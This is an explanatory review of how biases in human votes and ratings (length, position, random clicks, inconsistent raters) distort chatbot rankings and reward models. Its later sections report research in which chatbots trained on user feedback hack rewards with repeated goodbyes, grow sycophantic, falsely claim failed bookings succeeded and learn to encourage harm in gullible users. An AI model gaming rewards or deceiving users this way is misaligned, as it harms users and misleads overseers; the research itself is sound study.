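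The follow-up to the *RSI Arena* votes shows that even a score corrected for length is hard to interpret. The lowest-rated chatbot's median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508 after its agent trained it further on users' votes, and its style-controlled gap to a reference model narrowed from 207 points to 35. Either the extra text was useful, which seems likely after such short answers, or the correction was too small to remove the effect of such a large difference in length. Longer answers can't explain all the progress between the two rounds, since another chatbot gained 98 points while its answers stayed about the same length.

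### One weight for every prompt

Style control gives length the same weight whether the user wants a history of the Roman Empire or the capital of Peru. Several results above suggest that the weight varies. On compar:IA it was far larger among short answers than among long ones, and in *RSI Arena* it rose from 0.17 in the first round of votes to 0.39 in the second, although the margins of error overlap. *VisionArena* (2024), which collected votes on models that can interpret images, found that style control changed the ranking for captioning especially strongly. For model judges, *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) had GPT-4 compare answers to three prompts and found that its preference for length followed a different pattern for one of them. This makes it difficult to correct the verdicts afterwards without knowing the pattern for each prompt.

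An average weight can favour some models over others. Suppose half of the prompts ask for explanations, where being longer by one standard deviation adds 0.5 to a reply's log-odds, and half ask for simple facts, where it adds nothing. Style control settles on a weight of 0.25. Model A writes longer replies than its rivals only when someone asks for an explanation, and model B does so every time. If they are otherwise as good as their rivals, the results are:

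| | A: explanations | A: facts | B: explanations | B: facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gained from voters | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Subtracted by style control | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Left over | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

Voters gave both models the same advantage, but after the correction A is ahead by 0.125 on average and B is level with its rivals. The correction removed half of A's advantage, which is too little if the preference for long explanations is a bias and too much if people really needed the longer explanations. Separate weights for different kinds of prompt would help, but each would need enough votes, and someone would have to decide which kinds to separate.

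### Capping and matching

A developer can also limit length before anyone votes. The original PRISM study told its models to keep replies under 50 words, partly to reduce the influence of length and partly to avoid tiring participants. A cap is simple and works for any number of models, but one reply under 50 words can still be twice as long as another. *RSI Arena* limited answers to 2,048 tokens, and the longer one still won 72% of the time, so a generous cap may do almost nothing. A strict cap changes what the votes measure, because it favours models that are good at summarising over models that are good at explaining something complicated in full. Those votes are also weak evidence of how users would rate the same models without a cap.

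Matching compares only replies of similar length, without altering them. A developer with existing votes could keep only the battles in which the longer reply was less than 1.2 times the length of the shorter one. This requires no assumption about how strongly length affects voters, but it discards most of the data, and the remaining votes may be unrepresentative. If one model usually writes 100 words and another 400, their replies match only on unusual prompts, where at least one reply is far from its model's usual length.

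Hu and colleagues avoid discarding data by arranging for the compared replies to have similar lengths. Their method, AdapAlpaca, sorts replies into length intervals and has the judge compare each test reply with a reference reply from the same interval. This is practical for an automated test, where a computer can prepare reference replies of many lengths in advance. It would be harder on a public site, which has to produce a reply of the right length while the user waits.

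Sorting replies into groups can also make a score easy to manipulate. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* tested a score that averages a model's win rate over two groups, replies longer than the reference and replies shorter than it. Suppose a model wins only 10% of its comparisons, always with long replies. If someone cuts all its losing replies to a few words, the long group contains only wins and the short group only losses, so the score rises to 50%. In the paper's test, truncating bad replies raised the averaged score by 40.8 points, compared with 8.5 points for the paper's regression-based method, which is closer to style control. Asking a model to be brief or wordy also changed its win rate less under the regression, with a variation of 10%, compared with 15% for the averaged score and 26% with no correction.

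Capping, matching and style control all remove the choice of length from the comparison, but choosing the right length is part of writing a good reply. A model that answers a yes-or-no question in one line gets no credit for brevity if the judge sees only rivals that were also held to one line. For a developer choosing which model to release, uncorrected votes on replies of each model's natural length may better reflect what users will experience, even with some bias. To measure how much of the preference for longer replies is bias, researchers would have to lengthen a reply without adding anything useful and see whether people still prefer the longer version.

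## How much harm do random clicks do?

Random clicking is feedback given without regard to what the replies contain, unlike position, recency and length biases, which sway people while they judge a reply. Chatbot Arena may encourage it by accident, because visitors who only want to know which models wrote the replies have to vote to find out.

### What looks like random clicking

Suppose 1,000 people vote on two replies and each reply gets 500 votes. The voters may have clicked without reading, or they may have read both replies and found them about equally good. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, call careless votes "apathetic" and sincere votes on close or subjective questions "arbitrary". They argue that arbitrary votes aren't noise, because it is useful to know that two models do about equally well.

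Low agreement between raters doesn't prove that they were careless, because careful people can also disagree. In one test, four computer science students judged answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system. They had unlimited time and rated separate qualities, such as reasoning and organisation. Their agreement ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

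An even split in votes can also hide a large difference in quality. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) separates comparisons that are hard because the replies are similar in quality from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. If one reply contains an error that takes ten minutes to find, most voters will miss it, and the votes may split evenly although the replies differ greatly in quality. The Bradley–Terry model treats both cases as a small gap in quality.

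Some people form an opinion only when asked for one. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1964 study by Philip Converse in which people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave unrelated answers. The paper also cites evidence that people build preferences on the spot from whatever the question makes salient. Preferences formed this way can do more harm than random clicks. If many people without an opinion rely on the same cue, such as which reply looks more thorough, their votes are biased in the same direction, and collecting more votes won't cancel the error.

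Finally, some people vote to push a particular model up or down, which moves the ranking in a chosen direction instead of blurring it.

### What coin-flip votes do to a win rate

The vote equation's correction for a share r of random votes is simpler to write if p stands for model A's win rate among careful voters:

observed share for A = (1 − r)p + r/2

If a fraction r of votes are coin flips and model A's true win rate is p, A's measured lead over 50% is (1 − r)(p − 1/2), so every lead shrinks by the same proportion. With 20% coin flips, a true win rate of 60% becomes 58%, and the lead falls from 10 points to 8. The number of votes needed to detect a lead is inversely proportional to the square of the lead, so the site needs about 1/0.8² = 1.56 times as many votes.

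Random clicks matter most when two models are closely matched. According to *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, a typical Arena pair in which the stronger model wins at most 60% of decisive votes needs about 506 decisive votes for a reliable verdict. If another 20% of votes were random, it would need about 790. A pair with the median gap needs 26, which would rise to about 41.

Large gaps suffer more on the log-odds scale, which the Bradley–Terry model uses. With r at 20%, a win rate of 95% becomes 86%, and the log-odds fall from 2.94 to 1.82, a loss of 38%. For the 60% win rate, the loss is only 20%. This can put models in the wrong order if they meet different opponents. Suppose model A has only played a weak model, while model B has only played a middling one:

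| Comparison | True win rate | True log-odds | Observed win rate | Observed log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A against the weak model | 95% | 2.94 | 86% | 1.82 |
| Middling model against the weak one | 88% | 1.99 | 80% | 1.41 |
| B against the middling model | 70% | 0.85 | 66% | 0.66 |

A's true lead over the weak model is 2.94 and B's is 1.99 + 0.85 = 2.84, so A is slightly better. The leads estimated from the votes are 1.82 for A and 1.41 + 0.66 = 2.07 for B, so B comes out ahead. Random clicks shrink large gaps more than small ones, and A's lead over the weak model comes from a single lopsided comparison, while B's is the sum of two smaller gaps.

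The problem disappears if every pair of models is compared equally often and the share of random votes is constant, because the better model then still wins more votes in total. Arena shows new and leading models more often, but it reweights the votes to offset this, which should also limit the distortion. A developer who knows r can instead build it into the formula, as Christiano and colleagues did when they assumed a rate of 10%.

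### People who always press the same button

A bored voter may always press the same button rather than choose at random. This creates position bias, just as pressing Tab automatically would in Copilot Arena. If 20% of voters always pick the left-hand reply and the others choose A 60% of the time, A wins 68% of votes when it is on the left and 48% when it is on the right.

If the site shuffles the replies, A's average is 58%, the same as coin-flippers would have produced. The site can't distinguish the two kinds of careless voter from the overall result, but it can by comparing A's results on the left and right. Individual button-pressers are also easier to identify, because when two models are evenly matched and their sides are random, a careful voter has about a one in a million chance of choosing the left-hand reply 20 times in a row.

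### When carelessness depends on the question

So far, r has been the same for every pair of models. In practice, people may take more care over some comparisons than others, or some differences may be easier to see. Xing models this with an attention multiplier on the quality gap:

log-odds of a vote for A = default tendency + attention × quality gap

The default tendency includes the effects of position and format. If there is no default tendency and attention is constant, all the gaps shrink by the same factor and the ranking stays the same. If attention varies, the ranking can be wrong even when most voters get every comparison right.

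In Xing's example, A is better than B and B is better than C. At one strength of the effect, A beats each of the others 60% of the time, and B beats C 88% of the time. This could happen if C's faults are obvious next to B's style of answer but hard to notice next to A's. If each pair gets the same number of votes, A wins 60% of its battles and B wins 64%, so the Bradley–Terry model ranks B first.

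The inconsistency shows up when we add the gaps. A's log-odds against B are 0.4 and B's against C are 2.0, so A's against C should be 2.4, which means A should win 92% of the time. Xing looked for such mismatches in real Arena votes and found more than chance would produce. People who want different things from a chatbot could also cause them. The mismatches may not matter much for prediction, since *Similar Models, Broken Odds* found that methods that allow for them predicted new Arena votes almost no better.

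### How many votes are careless?

Zhao and colleagues simulated the effect on a ranking. They took 55,000 Arena votes on 64 models, assumed that they were all sound, and gave a random result to 1%, 5% or 10% of them. They followed three models:

| Model | Original rank | 1% random | 5% random | 10% random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |
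| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |

With 10% random votes, two of the three models moved five places, one up and one down. Llama-2-13b-chat fell two places at 5% and then rose at 10%, which looks like chance reshuffling among closely ranked models rather than a consistent shift in one direction. The three models together appeared in less than a tenth of the battles, so a few changed votes could move them many places. Models with many votes and clear gaps between them would move less.

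Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they had no way to estimate what share of real votes are careless, and no later work appears to have measured it directly for a public arena. The 10% used in the simulation is not evidence of the real share.

The expert check by Chiang and colleagues gives a rough upper estimate of r, the share of random votes. Suppose careful voters would have matched the experts as often as the experts matched each other (79% to 90%), and random voters would have matched them half the time. The voters actually matched the experts 73% to 83% of the time, so r would be (79 − 73)/(79 − 50) = 21% at the low ends of the ranges and (90 − 83)/(90 − 50) = 18% at the high ends. But sincere mistakes probably explain most of the gap, so the share of random votes was probably well below a fifth.

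Surge AI, which sells human-labelled data and so has an interest in the answer, disagreed with 52% of 500 Arena votes. That figure is not a rate of random clicking, because even coin flips between two replies would match the reviewers about half the time. The disagreement must largely reflect other things, such as different standards or how the votes were selected.

A site could use its own results to set an upper limit on r, the share of votes that are random. The weaker model in any pair wins at least r/2 of the votes, because it gets half of the random ones. If the worst model wins 3% of its battles with the best, at most 6% of the votes on that pair can be random. This estimate covers only decisive votes, and people may be less careless when one reply is obviously terrible.

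### Two votes out of 57,477

Rankings can also depend on a handful of votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that removing two of 57,477 Arena votes (0.003%) changed which model ranked first. Both votes were losses by the second-placed model, a version of GPT-4, to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Without them, it overtook another version of GPT-4.

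In the Bradley–Terry model, a vote's influence on a model's score is proportional to the difference between the result and the model's predicted chance of winning. That difference is 0.5 for a loss in an even match and 0.95 for a loss in a match the model had a 95% chance of winning. A careless click therefore harms a strong model most when its opponent is weak.

But the researchers chose the two votes for their influence. They estimated how much each vote affected the gap between the leaders, removed the most influential ones and recalculated the scores. Removing two votes at random would almost certainly have changed nothing. The result also doesn't show that the voters were careless. A language model rated the two preferences as atypical, but a person can sincerely prefer a weaker model's answer.

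Sports results help to interpret the finding because they contain no random clicks. The same method changed the top team in a set of 109,892 NBA games by removing only 17 (0.015%). Changing the top model in MT-bench, where expert annotators compared six models on 80 carefully designed questions, required removing 92 of 3,355 votes (2.7%). Huang and colleagues suggest that the experts and the questions made MT-bench less sensitive, but they also found that sensitivity depends on how far apart the scores are. When choosing a model, it is reasonable to treat the two versions of GPT-4 as effectively tied.

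### Can a site tell who read the replies?

The simplest check for random clicks is how long a voter took. The arena attached to *SlopBench* (2026), where visitors pick the sloppier of two pieces of AI writing, requires a minimum reading time and limits how fast people can vote. This stops instant clicks, but a careless voter can wait for the time to pass. A minimum time can also remove good votes, because a reader needs only a few seconds to reject a reply in the wrong language. Those are often the easiest comparisons, so discarding them would make large gaps between models look smaller. A site's typical voting time is also weak evidence about careless voting. Copilot Arena's median was 6 seconds, which was compatible with many people pressing Tab immediately.

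Zhao and colleagues suggest asking voters to explain their choices, both to make them think and to help identify careless votes. A written reason takes more effort to fake than a click, though a voter can have a chatbot write it. Fewer people would vote if asked for reasons, and those who like writing explanations may have different tastes from those who don't.

A website could instead record how people read. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, used webcams to estimate where workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk were looking, and logged their gaze and mouse positions about ten times a second. Some read steadily to the end, some went back to reread, and some barely read the reply. On average, the workers focused more on the early part of a reply.

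Mouse movement is the more practical signal because recording it needs no camera. It followed the workers' gaze closely for medium and long replies, which they had to scroll through, but only weakly for short ones. A still mouse therefore isn't evidence that a worker skipped reading a short reply.

These traces helped predict which reply a worker would prefer. Accuracy rose from about 55% using the text alone to 64% with gaze and mouse data. But the researchers chose the most useful features from the full dataset before testing, which may have inflated the result. Predicting a preference is also different from detecting carelessness, because a careful worker may spend longer on a reply they like or leave a bad one early.

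Chang and colleagues still relied on people to judge the workers' effort. They asked workers for a short summary after each conversation, and removed 24 of the 83 after reading weak or non-committal ones. Those 24 had done only 9.4% of the tasks. The researchers also set minimum levels of camera accuracy and recorded reading, so these figures aren't a precise measure of carelessness, even among paid workers.

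The French arena compar:IA can't compare a person's votes with those they cast last month, because it requires no account and keeps only short-term session identifiers, to protect privacy and make it easy to take part. Termignon and colleagues acknowledge that voting behaviour isn't fully observable and that voters who rely on superficial cues add noise. They regard the lack of payment or rewards as a sign that participation is spontaneous. But they expect more than 1.5 million students to use the site in 2026 through a digital skills programme, and a student completing an exercise may care less about the vote than someone who comes with a question.

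### Agreement with other people

A voter who disagrees with everyone may be clicking at random. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, give each voter k a number θ, which measures how closely their votes follow the overall ranking:

P(voter k prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ(a − b)))

A voter with a high θ nearly always chooses the stronger model, one with a θ of zero votes at random, and one with a negative θ tends to choose the weaker model. The computer estimates θ together with the models' scores, and the site can then warn or exclude voters whose θ is low.

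Few people vote often enough for this method. The dataset contained 33,000 votes from about 13,000 network addresses, but only 42 voters had cast at least 50 votes. Those 42 supplied 4,321 votes, so the method left out about 87% of the data and nearly all of the voters.

When the researchers altered some voters' records to imitate bad voters, the method scored about 90% at identifying them, on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. But even the "random" alteration changed every win into a tie or a loss. Someone who actually votes at random picks the original winner about half the time and has a θ near zero, so a cut-off at zero would miss roughly half of such voters.

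More seriously, whether a voter agrees with the ranking depends on taste as well as care. Suppose 70% of voters want detailed answers, 30% want short ones, and everyone reads carefully. A model that writes short answers wins 30% of its votes against one that writes detailed answers. If the site removes everyone who usually disagrees with the ranking, that share falls to zero, and the remaining votes look highly consistent.

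Keeping those voters in the calculation can be even worse. In *am-ELO*'s formula, a vote for a model lowers its score if the voter's θ is negative. This makes sense for someone who presses the wrong button on purpose, but a sincere voter with unusual taste would also lower the scores of the models they like.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates how reliable each rater is on the explicit assumption that every comparison has one true preference. That assumption is reasonable when raters judge which reply adds up a column of numbers correctly, but not when they judge which poem is more moving.

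Even small studies filter this way. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people compared 120 pairs of answers, and the researchers left out one person whose agreement with the others was 0.49, compared with 0.56 among the remaining five. Most disagreements among those five were between a tie and a vote for one answer, so someone can have low agreement just because they use the tie button differently.

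### Agreement with oneself

Showing a voter the same pair twice is fairer to people with minority preferences, because someone who always prefers short replies will pass. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares this with having an expert check the votes. On three of its four datasets, even an ideal expert check needed roughly 100 to 500 votes from each rater, because most of the comparisons were so close that a careful rater could easily disagree with the expert.

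For repeated pairs, let r be the share of coin flips and d the chance that a careful rater has no settled preference and guesses. Then

chance of giving the same answer twice = 1/2 + (1 − r)(1 − d)/2

If d is 10%, a rater who is always careful repeats their answer 95% of the time, while one who flips a coin on 20% of tasks repeats it 86% of the time. Telling the two apart takes about 60 repeated pairs, which is realistic for a paid rater but not for someone who votes once and leaves. A site could still show one repeat to each of 1,000 users and estimate the average, but it wouldn't learn which users were careless.

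Swapping the sides on the second showing gives more information about how someone votes. A careful voter chooses the same reply again, a random clicker does so half the time, and someone who always presses the same button switches replies every time.

A low score doesn't prove carelessness. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their judgments after three days and preferred the same reply in 68% of 75 comparisons. If d were zero, the formula would put r at 64%, which is hard to believe because the researchers had removed judgments with failed attention checks. The formula applies only approximately, since participants could also answer "about the same". Most of the choices that changed were ones where participants had called one reply only slightly better.

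Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in absolute ratings from two existing datasets. In the original PRISM study, where paid participants gave ratings from 1 to 100, they found 683 cases where the same person had rated nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of these (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

They then classified 44 of the inconsistencies in which the prompt, reply and model were the same. They attributed 25 to the lack of any real opinion, as with the greeting, and 14 to opinions made up on the spot. One person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Only four seemed to come from confusion or careless reading. The researchers inferred these causes from the content, and someone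 who clicks at random on a greeting could look the same as someone who has no opinion about it.

In the second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful a request to a chatbot was. When a rater scored two requests that meant the same thing in different words, the two scores differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. Raters who were more consistent than average gave harm scores 13 points higher than the others, and removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests.

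Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency is more than harmless noise around a shared average, but random clicking could be a simpler explanation. Random clicks on a scale from 0 to 100 average about 50, so if a request deserves 80 and 20% of ratings are random, the average falls to 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 50 = 74. A rater who gives every request 95 is also both very consistent and very strict, so filtering for consistency will favour such raters whether or not they read the requests.

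Under either explanation, a developer still can't tell which verdict is right for the 18.6%. The researchers found no demographic, ideological or psychological trait that predicted much of the inconsistency, so there was no obvious group of bad raters to screen out in advance. They also leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would improve a model trained on the results.

If the aim is only to rank models, a site doesn't have to decide whose votes to remove. Once it has an estimate of r from repeated pairs, it can reverse the formula for coin flips:

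true share for A = (observed share − r/2) / (1 − r)

With r at 20%, the correction turns an observed 58% back into 60%, and votes from people with unusual tastes still count. The correction doesn't restore the lost precision, and it is inaccurate if people are more careless about some pairs than others. Repeating pairs also doesn't distinguish carelessness from sincere indecision, so a site that counts every changed answer as a random click overestimates r and makes the gaps between models too large.

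## What does a model learn from biased feedback?

A reward model receives the text of a prompt and a reply, but not where the reply appeared on the screen or why the user clicked. It can learn a bias only if the bias leaves a pattern in the text. When users favour long replies, the chosen texts tend to be longer than the rejected ones. When they favour bold text, lists or flattery, those features appear more often in the chosen texts.

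### Which biases get through

Position bias normally leaves no such pattern. If a site shuffles its replies, every kind of text appears on the left about as often as on the right, so the bias only shrinks the gaps between scores, as it does in a ranking. But suppose a company always shows its new model's replies on top, and the new model uses more lists than the old one. The replies that users choose will contain more lists, even if users choose them only for their position, so the reward model will score lists higher. Recency bias could have the same effect if users always read one model's replies last.

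Random clicks weaken everything the reward model learns. They shrink the effects of a small length bias and a small gap in quality by about the same proportion, so the bias matters just as much relative to quality. If the developer trains harder to make up for the weak signal, the bias returns at full strength.

Leniency cancels out in pairwise comparisons, but a reward model trained on absolute ratings can learn which topics people rate generously, such as companionship. This does little harm when training compares replies to the same prompt, because adding the same bonus to all of them doesn't change which is best. It does more harm when leniency varies with the kind of reply. If a chatbot's most loyal users click thumbs-up on everything and mostly saw replies from an older version, the reward model will favour that version's style. A chatbot can also get the companionship bonus by turning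 a tax question into a friendly chat.

### How a small preference grows

Suppose that when two replies are equally good and only one has a list, users choose the one with the list 57% of the time. The reward model learns to score replies with lists 0.3 higher. The language model currently uses a list in 20% of its replies. For each prompt, the developer has the language model write four replies and trains it on the one with the highest score.

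If the four replies are otherwise equally good, one with a list wins whenever at least one has a list. The chance of that is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, so lists appear in 59% of the new training examples. If the model learns to use lists at that rate and the developer repeats the process, the share rises to 1 − 0.41⁴, or 97%. The share grows this much even though users were nearly evenly split, because the reward model always scores lists higher and each round starts from the result of the last. Real replies also differ in quality, so a bonus of 0.3 would change the winner only when replies are close in quality, and the share would grow more slowly.

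The penalty for drifting from the original model limits this growth. If training runs until it can improve no further,

chance of a reply after training ∝ chance before training × e^(score / β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and β is the strength of the penalty. In the example, the odds of a list start at 20 to 80, or 0.25, and training multiplies them by e^(0.3/β):

| β | Replies with a list after training |
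| --- | --- |
| 1 | 25% |
| 0.1 | 83% |
| 0.05 | 99% |

The votes are the same in all three rows, so the developer's choice of β matters as much as the voters' taste.

Unlike a list, which a reply either has or lacks, length can keep increasing. Suppose the lengths of a model's replies follow a bell curve, and each standard deviation of extra length adds 0.25 to the score. With β at 0.1, the average length rises by 0.25/0.1 = 2.5 standard deviations, so a typical new reply is longer than 99% of the old ones. Voters judged hardly any replies that long. On the French site compar:IA, voters' preference for longer answers weakened once answers were already long, but a reward model trained on few long examples may keep adding points for length.

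### A few hundred biased examples

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested how much biased data it takes to give a reward model a taste for formatting. They started with at most 71,600 pairs of replies, ranked by GPT-4's scores, and deleted every pair that contained the format they were studying. They then added a few pairs in which the two replies differed only in format, and labelled the formatted one as better. To test each reward model, they used 200 similar pairs, where an unbiased model should choose the formatted reply about half the time:

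| Biased pairs added, as a share of the data | Chose the reply with a list | Chose the reply with bold text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

Even the result in the last row required no more than about 500 added pairs. However, these pairs give an unusually clear signal, because nothing else differs between the two replies and the researchers had deleted any examples that might contradict it. Real votes give a less clear signal, but there are many more of them. In 49,865 votes from Chatbot Arena, 7.6% of the chosen replies contained bold text, compared with 4.5% of the rejected ones. For lists, the figures were 38.8% and 31.7%.

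Zhang and colleagues then used four of their reward models to train a version of Llama 3. Each time, Llama used more bold text and lists than before, even with the reward model trained on no biased pairs. In a second experiment, formatting increased more when the model kept writing new replies for the reward model to score than when it trained once on a fixed batch of replies. After one round with 20,000 prompts, the model already used about as much formatting as one trained on a fixed batch of 60,000, and later rounds added more. This fits the worked example, because a fixed batch contains only as many lists as the original model wrote.

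### Longer and more flattering replies

Kirk and colleagues found similar changes in the two PRISM-X models that they trained on people's ratings from the original PRISM study, which had 1,500 participants. They used direct preference optimisation, which makes the chosen replies more likely without a separate reward model.

Despite the 50-word cap on replies in the original study, the first replies of these two models were on average 71 characters longer than those of the other two. The cap may have failed because people can still prefer the longer of two short replies. Training on such choices teaches a model that longer is better, but gives it no examples of replies that are too long.

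On the researchers' ten-point scales, the trained models also scored 0.50 higher for sycophancy, 0.63 higher for relationship-seeking (acting like a friend rather than a tool) and 0.46 higher for specificity. They scored 0.11 lower for committing to clear opinions. These changes are modest, and some may come from length, since longer replies tended to score higher on the first three traits.

Users and models also influenced each other during a conversation. When either was more sycophantic, the other's next message tended to be more sycophantic too. Kirk and colleagues describe a cycle in which people reward certain traits, training strengthens them, and other kinds of reply become rarer in the data for the next round. Their experiment covered only one round, so what happens in later rounds is a prediction.

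### More hearts and more goodbyes

Han and colleagues tested training on user feedback in Meta's live chatbot. They made three versions, each with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and varied only the weight on the reward model that predicts hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version received at least a million prompts.

The rate of hearts rose by 9.7% with the lower weight and by 28% with the higher one. Hearts are rare, so the 28% rise was from about 1,000 per million replies to about 1,280. Scores from the helpfulness reward model fell by 4% and 16%, and safety scores also got worse.

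The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with the lower weight and 2.8% with the higher one. In the training data, messages with "bye" had been twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because users often leave a heart when they end a conversation. The reward model seems to have learned that goodbyes lead to hearts, although a pleasant conversation had often led to both. With the higher weight, the chatbot sometimes answered gibberish with repeated goodbyes. Both versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as before.

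This is reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The researchers saw obvious cases only with the higher weight, but more than half of the increase in goodbyes had already happened with the lower weight.

Goodbyes can't explain most of the extra hearts, though. If replies with "bye" were still twice as likely to receive a heart, a two-point rise in their share of replies would increase total hearts by only about 2%. Most of the 28% increase probably came from the more cheerful tone that the researchers noticed. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and companionship, and whether to call this a bias depends on what those users wanted. A cheerful companion may well be a better one, but the reward model was also poor at telling true replies from false ones and sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals.

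The length of replies changed by no more than 2%. Before training, Han and colleagues had checked that the reward model's scores were only weakly related to length. This kind of check requires developers to think of the feature in advance, and few would have thought of goodbyes.

### Learning which users to mislead

Hearts and thumbs can also reward behaviour that harms the user. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this with simulated users. One language model played the user and rated the replies, and the researchers trained a chatbot, usually Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, directly on the resulting thumbs-up and thumbs-down. They repeated this over several rounds in four settings:

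- In therapy conversations, users wanted support for harmful behaviour, such as taking drugs, and rewarded the chatbot for giving it.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool always failed, but the user couldn't see this.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful. Those who tried it had a good experience at first and rated the chatbot more highly.
- In political conversations, users rewarded agreement.

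The chatbot behaved almost entirely well at first, except for some of its advice, but it became harmful within a few rounds in all four settings. It encouraged drug use and violence, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, and agreed with extreme political views.

In a second version of the therapy setting, only some users rewarded harmful replies, and their background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up just 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to give them harmful replies while giving the others appropriate advice. Such a small group would hardly affect a ranking, but a chatbot can reply differently to different people, so it can earn a thumbs-up from these users without losing any from the rest. Removing the explicit hints of gullibility didn't prevent this.

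Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change, and they showed none when 2% of users were affected. This makes sense if the harmful replies depend on cues that the tests don't contain.

Williams and colleagues ran no experiments with real users, and they call the advice setting unrealistic. Their results show what training can do if some users reward harmful replies, but they do not measure how many users do so. OpenAI used real users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in the GPT-4o update it later withdrew, but the problem with that update was sycophancy, and other parts of the update may have contributed.

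The researchers also tried to prevent the harm by mixing in safety training data, but this did little in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. They then had another model remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot began to talk users out of booking, for example by questioning whether the weather was good enough for a trip to New York.

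### When one bias replaces another

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, argue that this is a general risk of correcting one bias at a time. It can happen even if the reward for the second feature never changes. Suppose a reward model adds 0.2 points for each standard deviation of length and 0.1 for each standard deviation of confident wording. Longer replies tend to sound less confident (a correlation of −0.5), because qualifications take up space. If both features follow bell curves and β is 0.1, then, in standard deviations,

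change in a feature = (its own reward − 0.5 × the other feature's reward) / 0.1

| | Change in length | Change in confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward for both features | +1.5 | 0 |
| Reward for length removed | −0.5 | +1.0 |
| Both rewards removed | 0 | 0 |

At first, the reward for longer replies cancels out the reward for confidence. Once the developer removes the reward for length, confidence rises by one standard deviation.

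To look for this in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained a small version of Llama with a standard reward model and subtracted points for every token. They used three levels of penalty, with four training runs at each:

| | No penalty | Medium penalty | Strong penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 61% | 61% | 62% |
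| Accuracy on trivia questions | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Stated confidence in trivia answers | 80% | 82% | 84% |

With the strong penalty, the model gave shorter replies and more wrong answers to the trivia questions, and stated them with slightly more confidence. Without a penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed close to their levels before training, so the penalty caused the drop in accuracy and the rise in confidence. The model's tendency to give in when a user challenged an answer did not clearly change.

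The researchers suggest that this happens because reward models give higher scores to confident wording, and a length penalty encourages the model to drop its qualifications. They didn't test directly whether the reward for confidence caused the change. Confidence rose by only four points while accuracy fell by 15, and the uncertainty range for accuracy with the strong penalty is 29% to 52%. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a length penalty can cause unexpected damage than that confidence replaced length. It also used only one reward model and one small language model.

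Developers can easily miss this kind of damage because they usually check a corrected reward model by having it score a fixed set of replies. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such check can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere or goes too far. In their proof, the same corrected reward model gives identical results on the fixed set in four cases, but training has different effects because the starting language models differ.

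They also retested a published length correction on five reward models. Across all replies to a set of test prompts, it reduced the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But training compares replies to the same prompt, and among those, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter replies. For three of them, the link with length was stronger than before the correction. They surveyed 30 published works on such corrections, and none had measured enough to rule out a new bias.

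### Does correcting several biases at once help?

In the worked example, removing both rewards solves the problem. Zhang and colleagues tried something similar with bold text and lists. They trained a reward model to produce two scores, one that followed the formatting and one trained to be unrelated to it, so that they could discard the first. The model then chose the reply with bold text in 50.5% of test pairs, down from 89%, and the reply with a list in 53%, down from 92.5%. Its accuracy on other tests stayed about the same or improved. When they instead deleted every pair containing either format, they lost 57% of the data, and accuracy fell in all four categories they tested.

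These results are for the reward model, so they don't rule out that a language model trained with it could start using emoji or exclamation marks. Correcting several biases in a reward model doesn't protect against others. Zhang and colleagues tested a reward model that other researchers had retrained to remove several biases, but not a bias towards lists. It chose the reply with a list in 68.5% of pairs before the retraining and 84% afterwards.

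Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend training a language model with the corrected reward model, or at least using the reward model to pick the best of several replies. They suggest then measuring both the corrected features and others, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy. Even then, a developer can only say that none of the measured features got worse. Correcting many features can also remove something useful. In PRISM-X, longer replies tended to be more specific, so a reward model corrected for everything linked to length may score specific answers too low.

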